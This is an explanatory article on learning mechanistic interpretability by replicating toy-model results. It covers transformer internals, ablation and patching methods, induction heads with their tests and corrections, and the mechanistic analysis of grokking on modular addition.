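# Learning interpretability by replicating published results on toy models

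## What replicating a toy-model result means, and who recommends it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the data, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. The *mechanistic interpretability quickstart guide*, a handout for a weekend hackathon, compares recovering that procedure to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets the ambitious goal of completely specifying the network's computation, potentially as explicitly as pseudocode.

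Researchers have come closest to that goal with toy models, which are networks small enough, or trained on a task simple enough, that a person might work out the whole mechanism. Newcomers are often advised to start by reproducing a known finding about one of these models. The usual choices include a pair of attention heads that continue repeated text, a network that learned to add hours on a clock face, small networks that store more properties than they have dimensions, and a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

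### The parts of a transformer

Many of these findings concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in ordinary text and may be numbers or game moves in a toy task. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later part of the network reads from this stream and adds to it. Many toy transformers have one or two layers, while Gaperon, the language model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

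A layer normally has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head multiplies the residual stream $x$ by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values: $Q = xW_Q$, $K = xW_K$, $V = xW_V$. The match between the query at one position and the key at another decides how much the first position takes from the second:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

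$d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. A mask blocks later positions, so the model cannot use them to predict the next token. The head then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the residual stream. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a head at the final word might put most of its weight on "Tower" and move information about the landmark to that final position.

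The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. As *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) points out in its review of the architecture, the output of the attention stage splits into a sum over individual heads. Leaving out a normalising step, a layer therefore performs two additions:

$$h \leftarrow h + \sum_j \text{head}_j(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

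After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since the final vector is a sum of contributions, a learner can multiply one head's contribution by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits that head raises or lowers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) applies the same projection to the residual stream at intermediate layers, to see whether the model favours a true answer or a false one supplied by the prompt at each layer.

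### Explaining a behaviour, and testing the explanation

A mechanistic explanation of a behaviour identifies the features involved (properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in its activations) and the steps by which the network's parts turn them into an output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a circuit as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. Unlike a plausible story, such an explanation predicts what will happen when somebody interferes with the parts. Three tests of these predictions recur in the literature.

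A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the network's activations. For example, a researcher might train one on the activations at the end of a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the common linear form, a logistic regression $P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(xW)$, where $x$ is the activation vector, $W$ is a learned set of weights and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

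Ablation removes or overwrites part of a network to see what the network's behaviour depends on. For example, a researcher might set one head's output to zero and check whether the model still continues a repeated phrase. Zero can be an unnatural value for a head that normally outputs something else, so researchers also substitute the head's average output, or its output on a randomly chosen other input. The result can still be hard to interpret. In his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of looking for where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Deleting a component may stop the model from answering "basketball", but the component may only have carried the information that the sentence is about sport,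 or that it is in English. Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable, because later components sometimes change their behaviour to make up for a deleted one.

Activation patching deals with the first of these problems by comparing two prompts that differ only in the detail being studied. Nanda's pair is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". The researcher runs the model on the Jordan prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Ruth prompt for comparison. The researcher then runs the Ruth prompt again, replacing one activation with the saved one from the Jordan run. If the output moves from baseball towards basketball, that activation carried information about which sport. Both prompts are in English and about sport, so neither fact can explain the change. The usual measure is the difference between the two answers' logits, which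 also cancels out anything that raises both equally.

Patching can also mislead when the researcher overwrites only a chosen direction within an activation. Nanda's 2024 list describes two directions, one that tracks the property but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but never varies in normal use. Their sum tracks the property and changes the output, so it passes the test even though the network was using neither direction to carry the property.

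### Why beginners start small

The most obvious reason to start with toy models is that experiments on them are quick. Nanda writes in his getting-started guide that someone who knows the basics should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes, and that a free notebook in a web browser is enough for models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training a toy model from scratch often takes minutes too, so a learner who suspects that a result depends on the random starting weights can train five more copies and compare the results. Nanda has also released twelve toy language models, with one to four layers, for learners who would rather skip the training.

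The data are also simpler, which lets a learner check more. A few lines of code generate the entire dataset for an arithmetic task, so the learner knows the right answer to every input and can often run the network on all of them. In experiments with synthetic features, the experimenter chose the features and can compare them with what a method recovers, whereas no one can list the regularities in the text that a language model learned from.

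Toy models are also easier to inspect. A matrix that compresses five inputs into two numbers has only ten weights, which fit on one line of a screen. In a one-layer transformer, each MLP neuron's output goes straight to the logits. Large models are much harder to inspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the relevant computation may be spread over many components, and that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token rather than behaviour over many tokens.

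Toy-model findings are also useful as test material because the answer is known. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) studies how to evaluate interpretability research by executing it. Its replication tasks include a network that does modular addition, one that classifies balanced brackets and one that finds the largest number in a list, as well as circuits from ordinary language models.

Toy models are convenient to study, but they are further removed from the systems that most people care about. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a toy transformer may differ from a large language model in architectural details, training objective, dataset and size. Finding a mechanism in a toy model therefore doesn't by itself show that large models have it too.

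### Four kinds of replication

People use "replication" for several activities that test different things. The least demanding is the rerun, which means running the original authors' code to reproduce their figures. A rerun can reveal missing files, a setting that the paper reported wrongly, or a figure that the released code does not produce. It cannot reveal a mistake that the code and the paper share, such as wrongly labelled data, because it repeats the mistake.

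A reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description and checking that the results appear. In doing so, a reader finds out how much the description left out. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) gives a rough indication of how much harder this is than rerunning existing code. Its benchmark removes functions from the code that accompanies machine-learning papers, then asks AI agents to fill the gaps from the paper's text and run the experiments. The agents' success fell sharply as more code was removed. These were AI agents from mid-2025, not human learners, so the size of the drop means little here, but anyone who has tried reimplementing a paper would expect a drop.

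When a reimplementation fails, it is hard to tell whether the original is wrong, the new code has a bug, or the two differ in some setting that neither reported. Success is easier to misread. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce, on openly available models, a finding that a language model writing rhymed verse chooses its rhyme word in advance and holds it at the line break. The original reported neither intervention strengths nor baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to infer them. They recovered the shape of the published curve, but none of their probes found the planned word at the line break, where the original had described it. They write that "Getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit". Their language models had up to 2.6 billion parameters, but a learner with a toy model can also miss this difference by stopping once the plots match.

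Re-analysis checks the interpretation of a result by applying a new test or method to the same trained model, or to a newly trained model of the same kind. A well-known example from language models, which Nanda's 2024 list recommends as training in scepticism, is Rank-One Model Editing. Its developers altered a model's weights so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome", and its answers to related questions changed to match. Later researchers tried a different kind of prompt and found that, after an edit that moved a landmark to Rome, merely mentioning the landmark could make the model say that Barack Obama was born there too. The edit had added a strong association with Rome and left the old fact in place. Rerunning the original tests, however carefully, would have confirmed the original success. But re-analysis depends on the new test being sound, and a disagreement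 between two methods does not by itself show which is wrong.

An extension changes the setup after a successful replication, for example by adding layers or using a different task or activation function, to investigate a question the paper didn't address. It can show how widely a finding applies, and of the four it is the most likely to reveal something new. But it is poor evidence about the original claim, since a mechanism that disappears in a changed network may still have been real in the original one. Replicating first matters because otherwise a researcher can't tell a limit of the finding from a bug in their own code.

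### Nanda's advice, 2022 to 2025

Much of the written advice to beginners comes from Nanda, and it has shifted over three years. In October 2022 he sorted the literature into four levels of priority in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*. The top level included a paper on superposition, the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. He called it a good introduction to concrete projects because the models are tiny and train quickly, the core results "should be easy to replicate", and the paper comes with a notebook and a list of follow-up ideas. He was more tentative about his own analysis of a network that learned modular addition, which he said was "maybe" a good first paper to replicate. He added that its techniques do not really generalise, so even then he was recommending it as practice.

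His getting-started guide, which links to that list, turns the suggestion into a procedure. The learner first covers the fundamentals: train a simple image classifier, understand how a transformer works, and complete a set of coding tutorials well enough to follow about 80 percent of the solutions. At least a third of the time should go into writing code. The guide then offers three routes, and Nanda recommends the one that builds on a paper for anyone with no strong preference. The learner picks a paper that excites them, loads the relevant model and checks the claims while reading, aiming to replicate most of the paper. They also ask where each technique would break, which parts look cherry-picked, and which claims "feel most suspicious". They write up the claims and limitations in their own words before extending the work, and the default extension is to test whether the claims hold in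 other models.

By 2024, Nanda's list put less emphasis on toy models. The second version keeps the superposition paper among the foundational works but drops the remark about easy replication, and Nanda's main criticism is that the paper studies only toy models. The modular addition work is in a bonus group that he does not consider essential reading. He still favours replication, and reports getting a great deal of value from replicating a circuit that works out which of two people a sentence should name next. That circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a modest but real language model.

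His September 2025 guide sets a faster pace. He allows at most a month, or about 200 working hours, for the basics and warns against spending it reading papers without writing code. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour at the end of each to review what went wrong. After that, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising.

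The guide suggests seven starter projects. Three come under the heading of replicating and extending a paper:

- the finding that chat models refuse harmful requests by way of a single direction in their activations
- a set of methods for studying models that reason in text before they answer
- probes that separate true statements from false ones, to be rebuilt on a more modern model

The other four are open exploration: tracing how a small Google language model arrives at an output, extracting a secret word from models trained to hide it, examining models that became broadly malicious after training on a narrow bad task, and studying cases where a model's written reasoning does not match how it reached its answer. Three of the seven projects are therefore replications, but none replicates work on toy models, and all seven use language models.

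That is deliberate, because the same guide lists toy models trained on algorithmic tasks first among the field's past fads, which fits Nanda's broader loss of faith in full reverse engineering. He no longer recommends working on them. But he intentionally places this warning after the throwaway projects, and explains that a beginner's first few projects can be unoriginal or follow fads because their only purpose is to teach. Spending three days rebuilding the modular addition result is therefore consistent with his advice, though the guide would no longer recommend it. Nanda also says that the guide is his own opinion, and many of its links lead to his own work.

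## Induction heads: rebuilding a two-layer attention circuit

Ordinary text repeats itself. Names tend to recur within a news story, and forum posts quote earlier posts word for word. If a model can detect that it is inside a repeated passage, it can predict the rest with very little error. An induction head is an attention head that exploits this repetition by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the mechanism in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. The circuit makes a good first replication because it needs only two heads and the standard test runs on GPT-2 without any training.

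### How the two heads work together

Suppose a passage mentions "Dursley", which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Later the passage reaches "Mrs Durs", and the model has to predict the next token.

The circuit starts with a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "ley", this head copies the identity of "urs" into the residual stream. The stream at that position then encodes both the current token, "ley", and the previous token, "urs", in different directions.

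The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "urs", its query encodes the current token, "urs". Its keys are computed from the directions the previous-token head writes to, so the key at "ley" also encodes "urs". The query matches this key, so the head attends to "ley". The value at that position encodes "ley", so the head's output raises the logit for "ley".

Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, because the output of an earlier head feeds the keys of a later one. Leaving out position and normalisation, the induction head's score for attending from position $i$ back to position $j$ is roughly

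$$e(t_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

Here $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, $W_{QK}^{(2)}$ combines the induction head's query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ combines the previous-token head's value and output matrices. The score is high when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token. A head in the first layer has only the embeddings to work with, so its score is

$$e(t_i)^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, e(t_j)$$

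One layer isn't enough for induction because a first-layer score can depend on the token at $j$ but not on the preceding token, which induction requires. A one-layer model could still learn that "urs" should attend to "ley" because the pair is common in its training data, but it couldn't do the same for a pair that never appeared there.

One-layer models sometimes come close to induction. Elhage and colleagues found heads that handle names the tokeniser splits only in some contexts. "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, so the head attends from "R" back to the whole name and predicts "alph". This depends on the model having learned which fragments belong to which names.

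In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda describes an experiment that tests this explanation. It used transformers whose keys mix each token with its predecessor, in a proportion the model learns. This change supplies the missing shift directly, so a single layer should be able to do induction. One-layer models with the change were much better than ordinary ones at using earlier context.

### The repeated-sequence test

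The learner draws perhaps 50 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, writes the sequence out twice in a row, and runs the model on it. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict them only from the repetition, not from anything it learned about English.

The learner then compares the model's loss on the two copies. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A uniform guess gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats per token. On the first copy no model can do better than that on average, and a language model will usually do worse, since it assigns more probability to continuations that would make sense in English. A first-copy loss of 12 or 13 is therefore not a sign of a bug. The loss should fall sharply from the second token of the second copy onwards. The first token of that copy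 stays unpredictable, because nothing marks where the repeat begins.

The next step is to find the heads responsible. If the random sequence has $T$ tokens, an induction head in the second copy should attend exactly $T-1$ positions back, to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. Numbering positions from zero, the induction score of head $h$ is its average attention to those positions:

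$$s_h = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=0}^{T-2} A^{h}_{T+i,\; i+1}$$

A head with a score near 1 does almost nothing else on this input, and it appears as a diagonal stripe on a heat map of the attention pattern. The offset is easy to get wrong by one. A head that attends $T$ positions back attends to the earlier copy of the current token, and copying that would repeat the current token instead of continuing the sequence.

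The score measures only where a head attends. Nanda describes "anti-induction" heads that attend to the same place as induction heads but make the token there less likely. A learner therefore also needs to measure what the head writes, for example by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix and checking whether the attended token's logit goes up. *Induction heads*, one learner's account of rebuilding the test on GPT-2 Small, uses both kinds of score. Its first version contained a wrong formula, and the corrected version documents the mistake and adds an automatic test that fails if anyone restores the old formula. It also notes that its copying score ignores normalisation and whatever later layers do with the head's output.

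Finally, the learner ablates the top-scoring heads. The loss on the second copy should rise, while the loss on the first copy should barely change. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads gives a baseline. Ablating several heads together is worthwhile because GPT-2 has more than one induction head, and the others may compensate for a missing one. Nanda has mapped induction heads in 40 open-source models and found many in most of them, but he doesn't know why models need so many. One of his guesses is that two heads with the same attention pattern can carry more information than one. Another is that different heads detect matches of different lengths.

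These ablations show that the heads matter for copying, but not that they get their keys from a previous-token head. The learner can test this by ablating the previous-token head and checking whether the diagonal stripe in the later heads fades. This test matters particularly in GPT-2, because its residual stream contains position embeddings, which Elhage and colleagues point out make a second algorithm possible. One head could find the earlier copy of the current token and pass its position to a later head, which then attends one position further along. Both algorithms would give the same induction score.

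### The phase change in training

Examining a finished model can reveal induction heads but not when they formed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and performed more than 50,000 attention head ablations to test whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th.

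That difference appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed constant for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve showed a bump. The pattern held for every model size examined, provided the model had more than one layer. According to Nanda, the largest model had about 13 billion parameters.

Olsson and colleagues distinguish causal from correlational evidence when they grade the case that induction heads drive in-context learning. In small attention-only models, they call the evidence strong and causal because deleting the heads made in-context learning worse. They also changed the architecture so that induction heads formed more easily, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the heads. For small models with MLPs, they still claim strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute,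 but only medium evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning.

For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational. Anything else that forms in the same window of training could be responsible for part of the improvement. These models' many layers and MLPs also make it much harder to read a mechanism from the weights, so the paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head can meet that definition without using the two-step circuit from the toy model. In the interview, Nanda accepts that most of the paper's results would hold equally well if the heads used the position-based algorithm instead.

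Repeating this study takes more work than testing a finished model, because the learner has to save many checkpoints during training and plot the loss, the in-context learning measure and the induction scores on the same axis. Chris Olah, who led the original project, wrote in a 2023 update that several researchers had reproduced the general results about induction heads. For the narrower phase change result, Connor Kissane published a notebook that TransformerLens, a software library for experiments on model internals, lists as a partial replication. Outside checks are useful here because, according to Nanda, the original team more than once found major bugs that invalidated results and had to rerun experiments.

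A learner without the computing power to train on billions of tokens can use synthetic sequences instead. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) offers a good design. Each training sequence contains the same random segment twice, with random filler of varying length before, between and after the copies. Every training step uses new sequences, so the network can't memorise them. The paper compares one-layer and two-layer attention-only transformers, testing both on the second copy of the segment. The tests include token distributions and segment lengths that differ from those used in training.

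The filler matters because if the second copy always began 50 tokens after the first, a one-layer model could learn to attend 49 positions back and copy the token there. It would pass the repeated-sequence test without doing induction, and the learner might wrongly conclude that one layer is enough. Testing on a new segment length also catches this shortcut.

### A library bug and an overstated simplification

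Induction heads have held up under repeated examination, but some of the original claims about the toy models needed correction, including how many heads take part in the circuit. Elhage and colleagues measured the link between an earlier head and a later one by multiplying the relevant weight matrices, taking the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and dividing it by the norms of the separate matrices. The resulting diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, and only through their keys.

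The diagram was wrong. To speed up the calculation, a software library written by the team changed the order of the matrices. Reordering is safe for some quantities: $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace, and for square matrices the same eigenvalues. It isn't safe for the Frobenius norm, as a small example shows:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \|AB\|_F=0,\quad \|BA\|_F=1$$

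The faulty calculation responded very strongly to the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, and it filtered out most other links. With the bug fixed, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only that one diagram. The team thanked readers by name in the paper's acknowledgements for spotting typos, but wrote in the correction only that it "became aware" of the bug, without naming anyone. We therefore don't know whether a replication caught it. A reimplementation that computed the norm directly would have caught it, but rerunning the code with the same library would have reproduced the wrong diagram.

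Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, objected to a different claim, about one-layer models. Elhage and colleagues described these models as a collection of bigrams, which predict the next token from the current one, and skip-trigrams, which also use one earlier token. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit for "mind". Elhage and colleagues argued that one can read these patterns from the weights.

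Shlegeris pointed out that attending more to one token means attending less to the others, because the softmax weights must sum to one. The effect of an earlier token therefore depends on what else is in the context. He built a task with four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model receives the first three letters and must predict the fourth.

Skip-trigrams can't solve it. They can only add a contribution $f$ from the first letter to a contribution $g$ from the second, with a positive total favouring T. The task then requires

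$$f(A)+g(C)>0,\quad f(B)+g(D)>0,\quad f(A)+g(D)<0,\quad f(B)+g(C)<0$$

Adding the first pair of inequalities shows that the sum of all four terms is positive, and adding the second pair shows that it is negative, so the inequalities cannot all hold. Yet a one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the task. When B is present, one head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing. When B is absent, that head attends to C or D and writes the right answer for strings that begin with A. The other head does the same for strings that begin with B.

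The original paper mentioned only in a footnote that the softmax makes attention depend on every earlier token. Learners can go wrong by reading a table of large weights one entry at a time, because a strong attention score may exist only to draw attention away from something else. It is less clear how much this matters in trained language models. Shlegeris reports that participants in a Redwood training programme found the skip-trigram description a fair but not excellent fit.

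### How much of the behaviour does the circuit explain?

Redwood also tested the two-head explanation with causal scrubbing, which replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the explanation with the corresponding activation from another text, chosen at random. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They then measured the loss at tokens after which induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the researchers fed the induction heads unrelated text. The percentages below show how much of this 0.053 gap each explanation recovered when they scrubbed the inputs to the induction heads'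 queries, keys and values, first separately and then together.

| Explanation tested | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circuit: keys from the previous-token head, queries and values from the token embeddings | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the other first-layer heads, using their average attention to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
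| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Runs the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads in full | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Goes back to the three-token version, but treats the same-token heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for tokens where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an" | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

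The "same-token" heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer this gives the same output as attending to the current token alone, because all the copies have the same embedding. The fourth explanation recovers the most, but it leaves four heads running in full without describing what they do. The last explanation recovers nearly as much and is more specific.

The Redwood researchers conclude that the standard explanation is "quite incorrect" for these heads. The 35 percent rules out the standard circuit as a complete account, but the circuit could still be part of one. The claim about keys, which is central to the induction mechanism, recovered 79 percent when tested separately. The claim about queries did worst, which suggests that the induction heads match on more than the current token. In the AXRP interview, Nanda gives the example of a headline, "Red cat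 found in Berkeley", that appears again in the text below it. A repeated "Red cat found in" is much better evidence that "Berkeley" comes next than a repeated "in" alone.

The result was also partly expected. When the Redwood team asked some of the induction-head researchers to guess the figure beforehand, their guesses were roughly right. Elhage and colleagues had called the two-head circuit the "minimal" way to build an induction head and mentioned that some heads match further back. Nanda still considers the strict circuit correct and important, but he told the podcast that the paper's claim that small models often use only K-composition, from a single first-layer head, was "probably just wrong".

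A learner who runs only the repeated-sequence test can't tell how many tokens an induction head matches on. A head that matches on one token and a head that matches on three both pass, because in a repeated random sequence all the preceding tokens match as well. One way to tell them apart is to repeat only a pair of tokens in otherwise random text and compare the result with that of a longer repeat.

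In 2024, Aaditya Singh and colleagues held chosen activations fixed throughout the training of small transformers to find out what each part of the induction circuit needs in order to form. They found that several induction heads contribute additively to the same behaviour, and they traced the sudden phase change to the interaction of three smaller subcircuits. A learner could attempt this extension after reproducing the phase change, since the models are small and the intervention is simple to describe.

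In 2025 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported that larger language models copy in two ways. Besides the familiar heads that copy token by token, they found heads that copy whole words, including words made of several tokens, and also help translate words between languages. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied exactly. The standard test uses random token sequences, which contain few meaningful words, so it is well suited to finding the token-level heads but would mostly miss the word-level ones.

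## Modular addition: rebuilding the analysis of grokking

A network sometimes fits its training data almost perfectly, keeps failing on unseen examples for a long time, and then starts to generalise. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delayed generalisation in *Grokking*. They trained small two-layer transformers on part of a table, such as every sum or quotient of two numbers modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

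In the best-known run from the original grokking paper, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right.

The network took much longer to generalize when it had less training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 percent of the entries used for training, cutting the training data by a further 1 percent increased the median training time by 40 to 50 percent. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most of the other methods Power and colleagues tried. They also plotted the output weights for modular addition in two dimensions and found that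 the numbers lay in a circle, but they did not work out how the network used the circle.

### What the follow-up reproduced and what it added

The explanation began with a replication. Tom Lieberum, an independent researcher, reproduced grokking on modular subtraction and found that one layer was enough, even without the usual normalising step. He also noticed that the network's activations rose and fell periodically with its inputs. Nanda, who had reproduced grokking with Noa Nabeshima, then reverse-engineered a network trained on addition modulo 113. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) presented the result online with a notebook of code. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with other random seeds, network sizes and moduli.

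The delay, its dependence on data and weight decay, and the circular plots were already known. The algorithm and the measurements that track its formation during training were new. Nanda stresses that he had not thought of the algorithm before he found it in the weights.

### How the network adds

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 + 20 is 7. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda describes the network's method as rotation around a circle. Turning through one angle and then another adds the two angles, and a full turn ends where it began, so the sum wraps around without a separate step.

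Each number $a$ sits on the circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus, and $k$ is a chosen whole number called the frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when $k=1$, while with $k=14$ each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The point for $a$ has coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

Storing these coordinates is easy, because the embedding matrix is a lookup table with separate entries for every number. The network never has to compute a sine. The harder part is combining $a$ and $b$, which it does through two standard identities:

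$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A third identity compares the result with each candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The left-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so the logit for $c$ is roughly

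$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive coefficients.

Take $p=7$, $a=3$ and $b=6$. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and the number 6 has (0.623, −0.782). The first two identities combine them into (−0.223, 0.975), which is exactly the point for the number 2. The third identity then scores the seven candidates:

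| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer ranks first with a score of 1, and the runners-up score 0.62. Adding the second frequency raises the right answer's score to 2, and the next-highest score is 0.40. Doubling the first frequency's coefficient instead would give 2 and 1.25, so adding a second frequency separates the right answer from the others much better than using a larger coefficient.

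The problem is worse with 113 numbers on the circle. Frequency 14 gives 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the answer 8 away, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full turn. Every other frequency also gives 0.998 for a wrong answer at some other distance. To match the loss of Nanda's network, a network using one frequency would have to multiply its cosines by more than 10,000, and weight decay penalizes such large weights. At frequency 35, the answer 8 away scores −0.990, so adding the two frequencies eliminates it. The answer 16 away still scores high on both, but it scores below zero at frequency 52.

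The products in the first two identities require a non-linear operation, which the transformer can perform in its attention heads and its MLP. At the final token, each attention head divides its attention almost entirely between $a$ and $b$. The share going to $a$ is close to 0.5 plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. The head multiplies that share by the values it copies, which also contain waves, so its output includes products. Two of the four heads form products this way. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical outputs, so together they just strengthen the embedded waves. The MLP also forms products through its activation function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Nanda and Lieberum call the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted".

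### Training the network and reading its weights

A learner who follows the published setup works through these steps:

1. Write out all 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs and put a random 30 percent of them, about 3,830, in the training set. The rest form the test set, which therefore covers every input the network hasn't seen.
2. Build a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, leaving out normalisation. The input is "a b =", and the prediction comes from the position of the equals sign.
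3. Train on the whole training set at every step for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The optimiser is AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Save copies of the weights along the way.
4. Wait for the test loss to fall. The network finishes memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the test loss doesn't collapse until around epoch 10,000.
5. Take a Fourier transform of the embedding matrix and plot how strongly each frequency appears.
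6. Do the same for the matrix that maps MLP neurons directly to logits, which is the product of the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding. The frequencies that stand out here are the ones the network uses for its answer.
7. Remove these frequencies from the logits one at a time and record the loss. Then remove everything else and keep only these frequencies.

The Fourier transform in step 5 is only a change of basis. The learner builds a 113 × 113 matrix $F$ whose rows are a constant and 56 pairs of waves, $\cos(2\pi kx/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi kx/113)$. The rows are orthogonal and scaled to length one. If $W_E$ is the embedding matrix with one row per number, then $FW_E$ has one row per wave, and the length of each row measures how much the embedding uses that wave. An embedding with no periodic structure would give rows of similar length, whereas in the grokked network a few rows are long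 and the rest are close to zero.

For step 7, the learner treats the logit for each answer as a 113 × 113 table over $a$ and $b$, transforms it along both axes, sets the chosen components to zero and transforms back.

*Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs with the same modulus, data split and number of epochs, gives a running time of about 21 minutes on an L4 graphics card and roughly 3 hours on an ordinary processor.

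Nanda and colleagues released a notebook, and the ARENA course, a programme of coding exercises in AI safety, includes the analysis as an optional track. In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) describes working through that track with a colleague after finishing most of the course. He calls the track "a step up in difficulty". His notebook borrows heavily from the course's code, so it falls between a rerun and a reimplementation.

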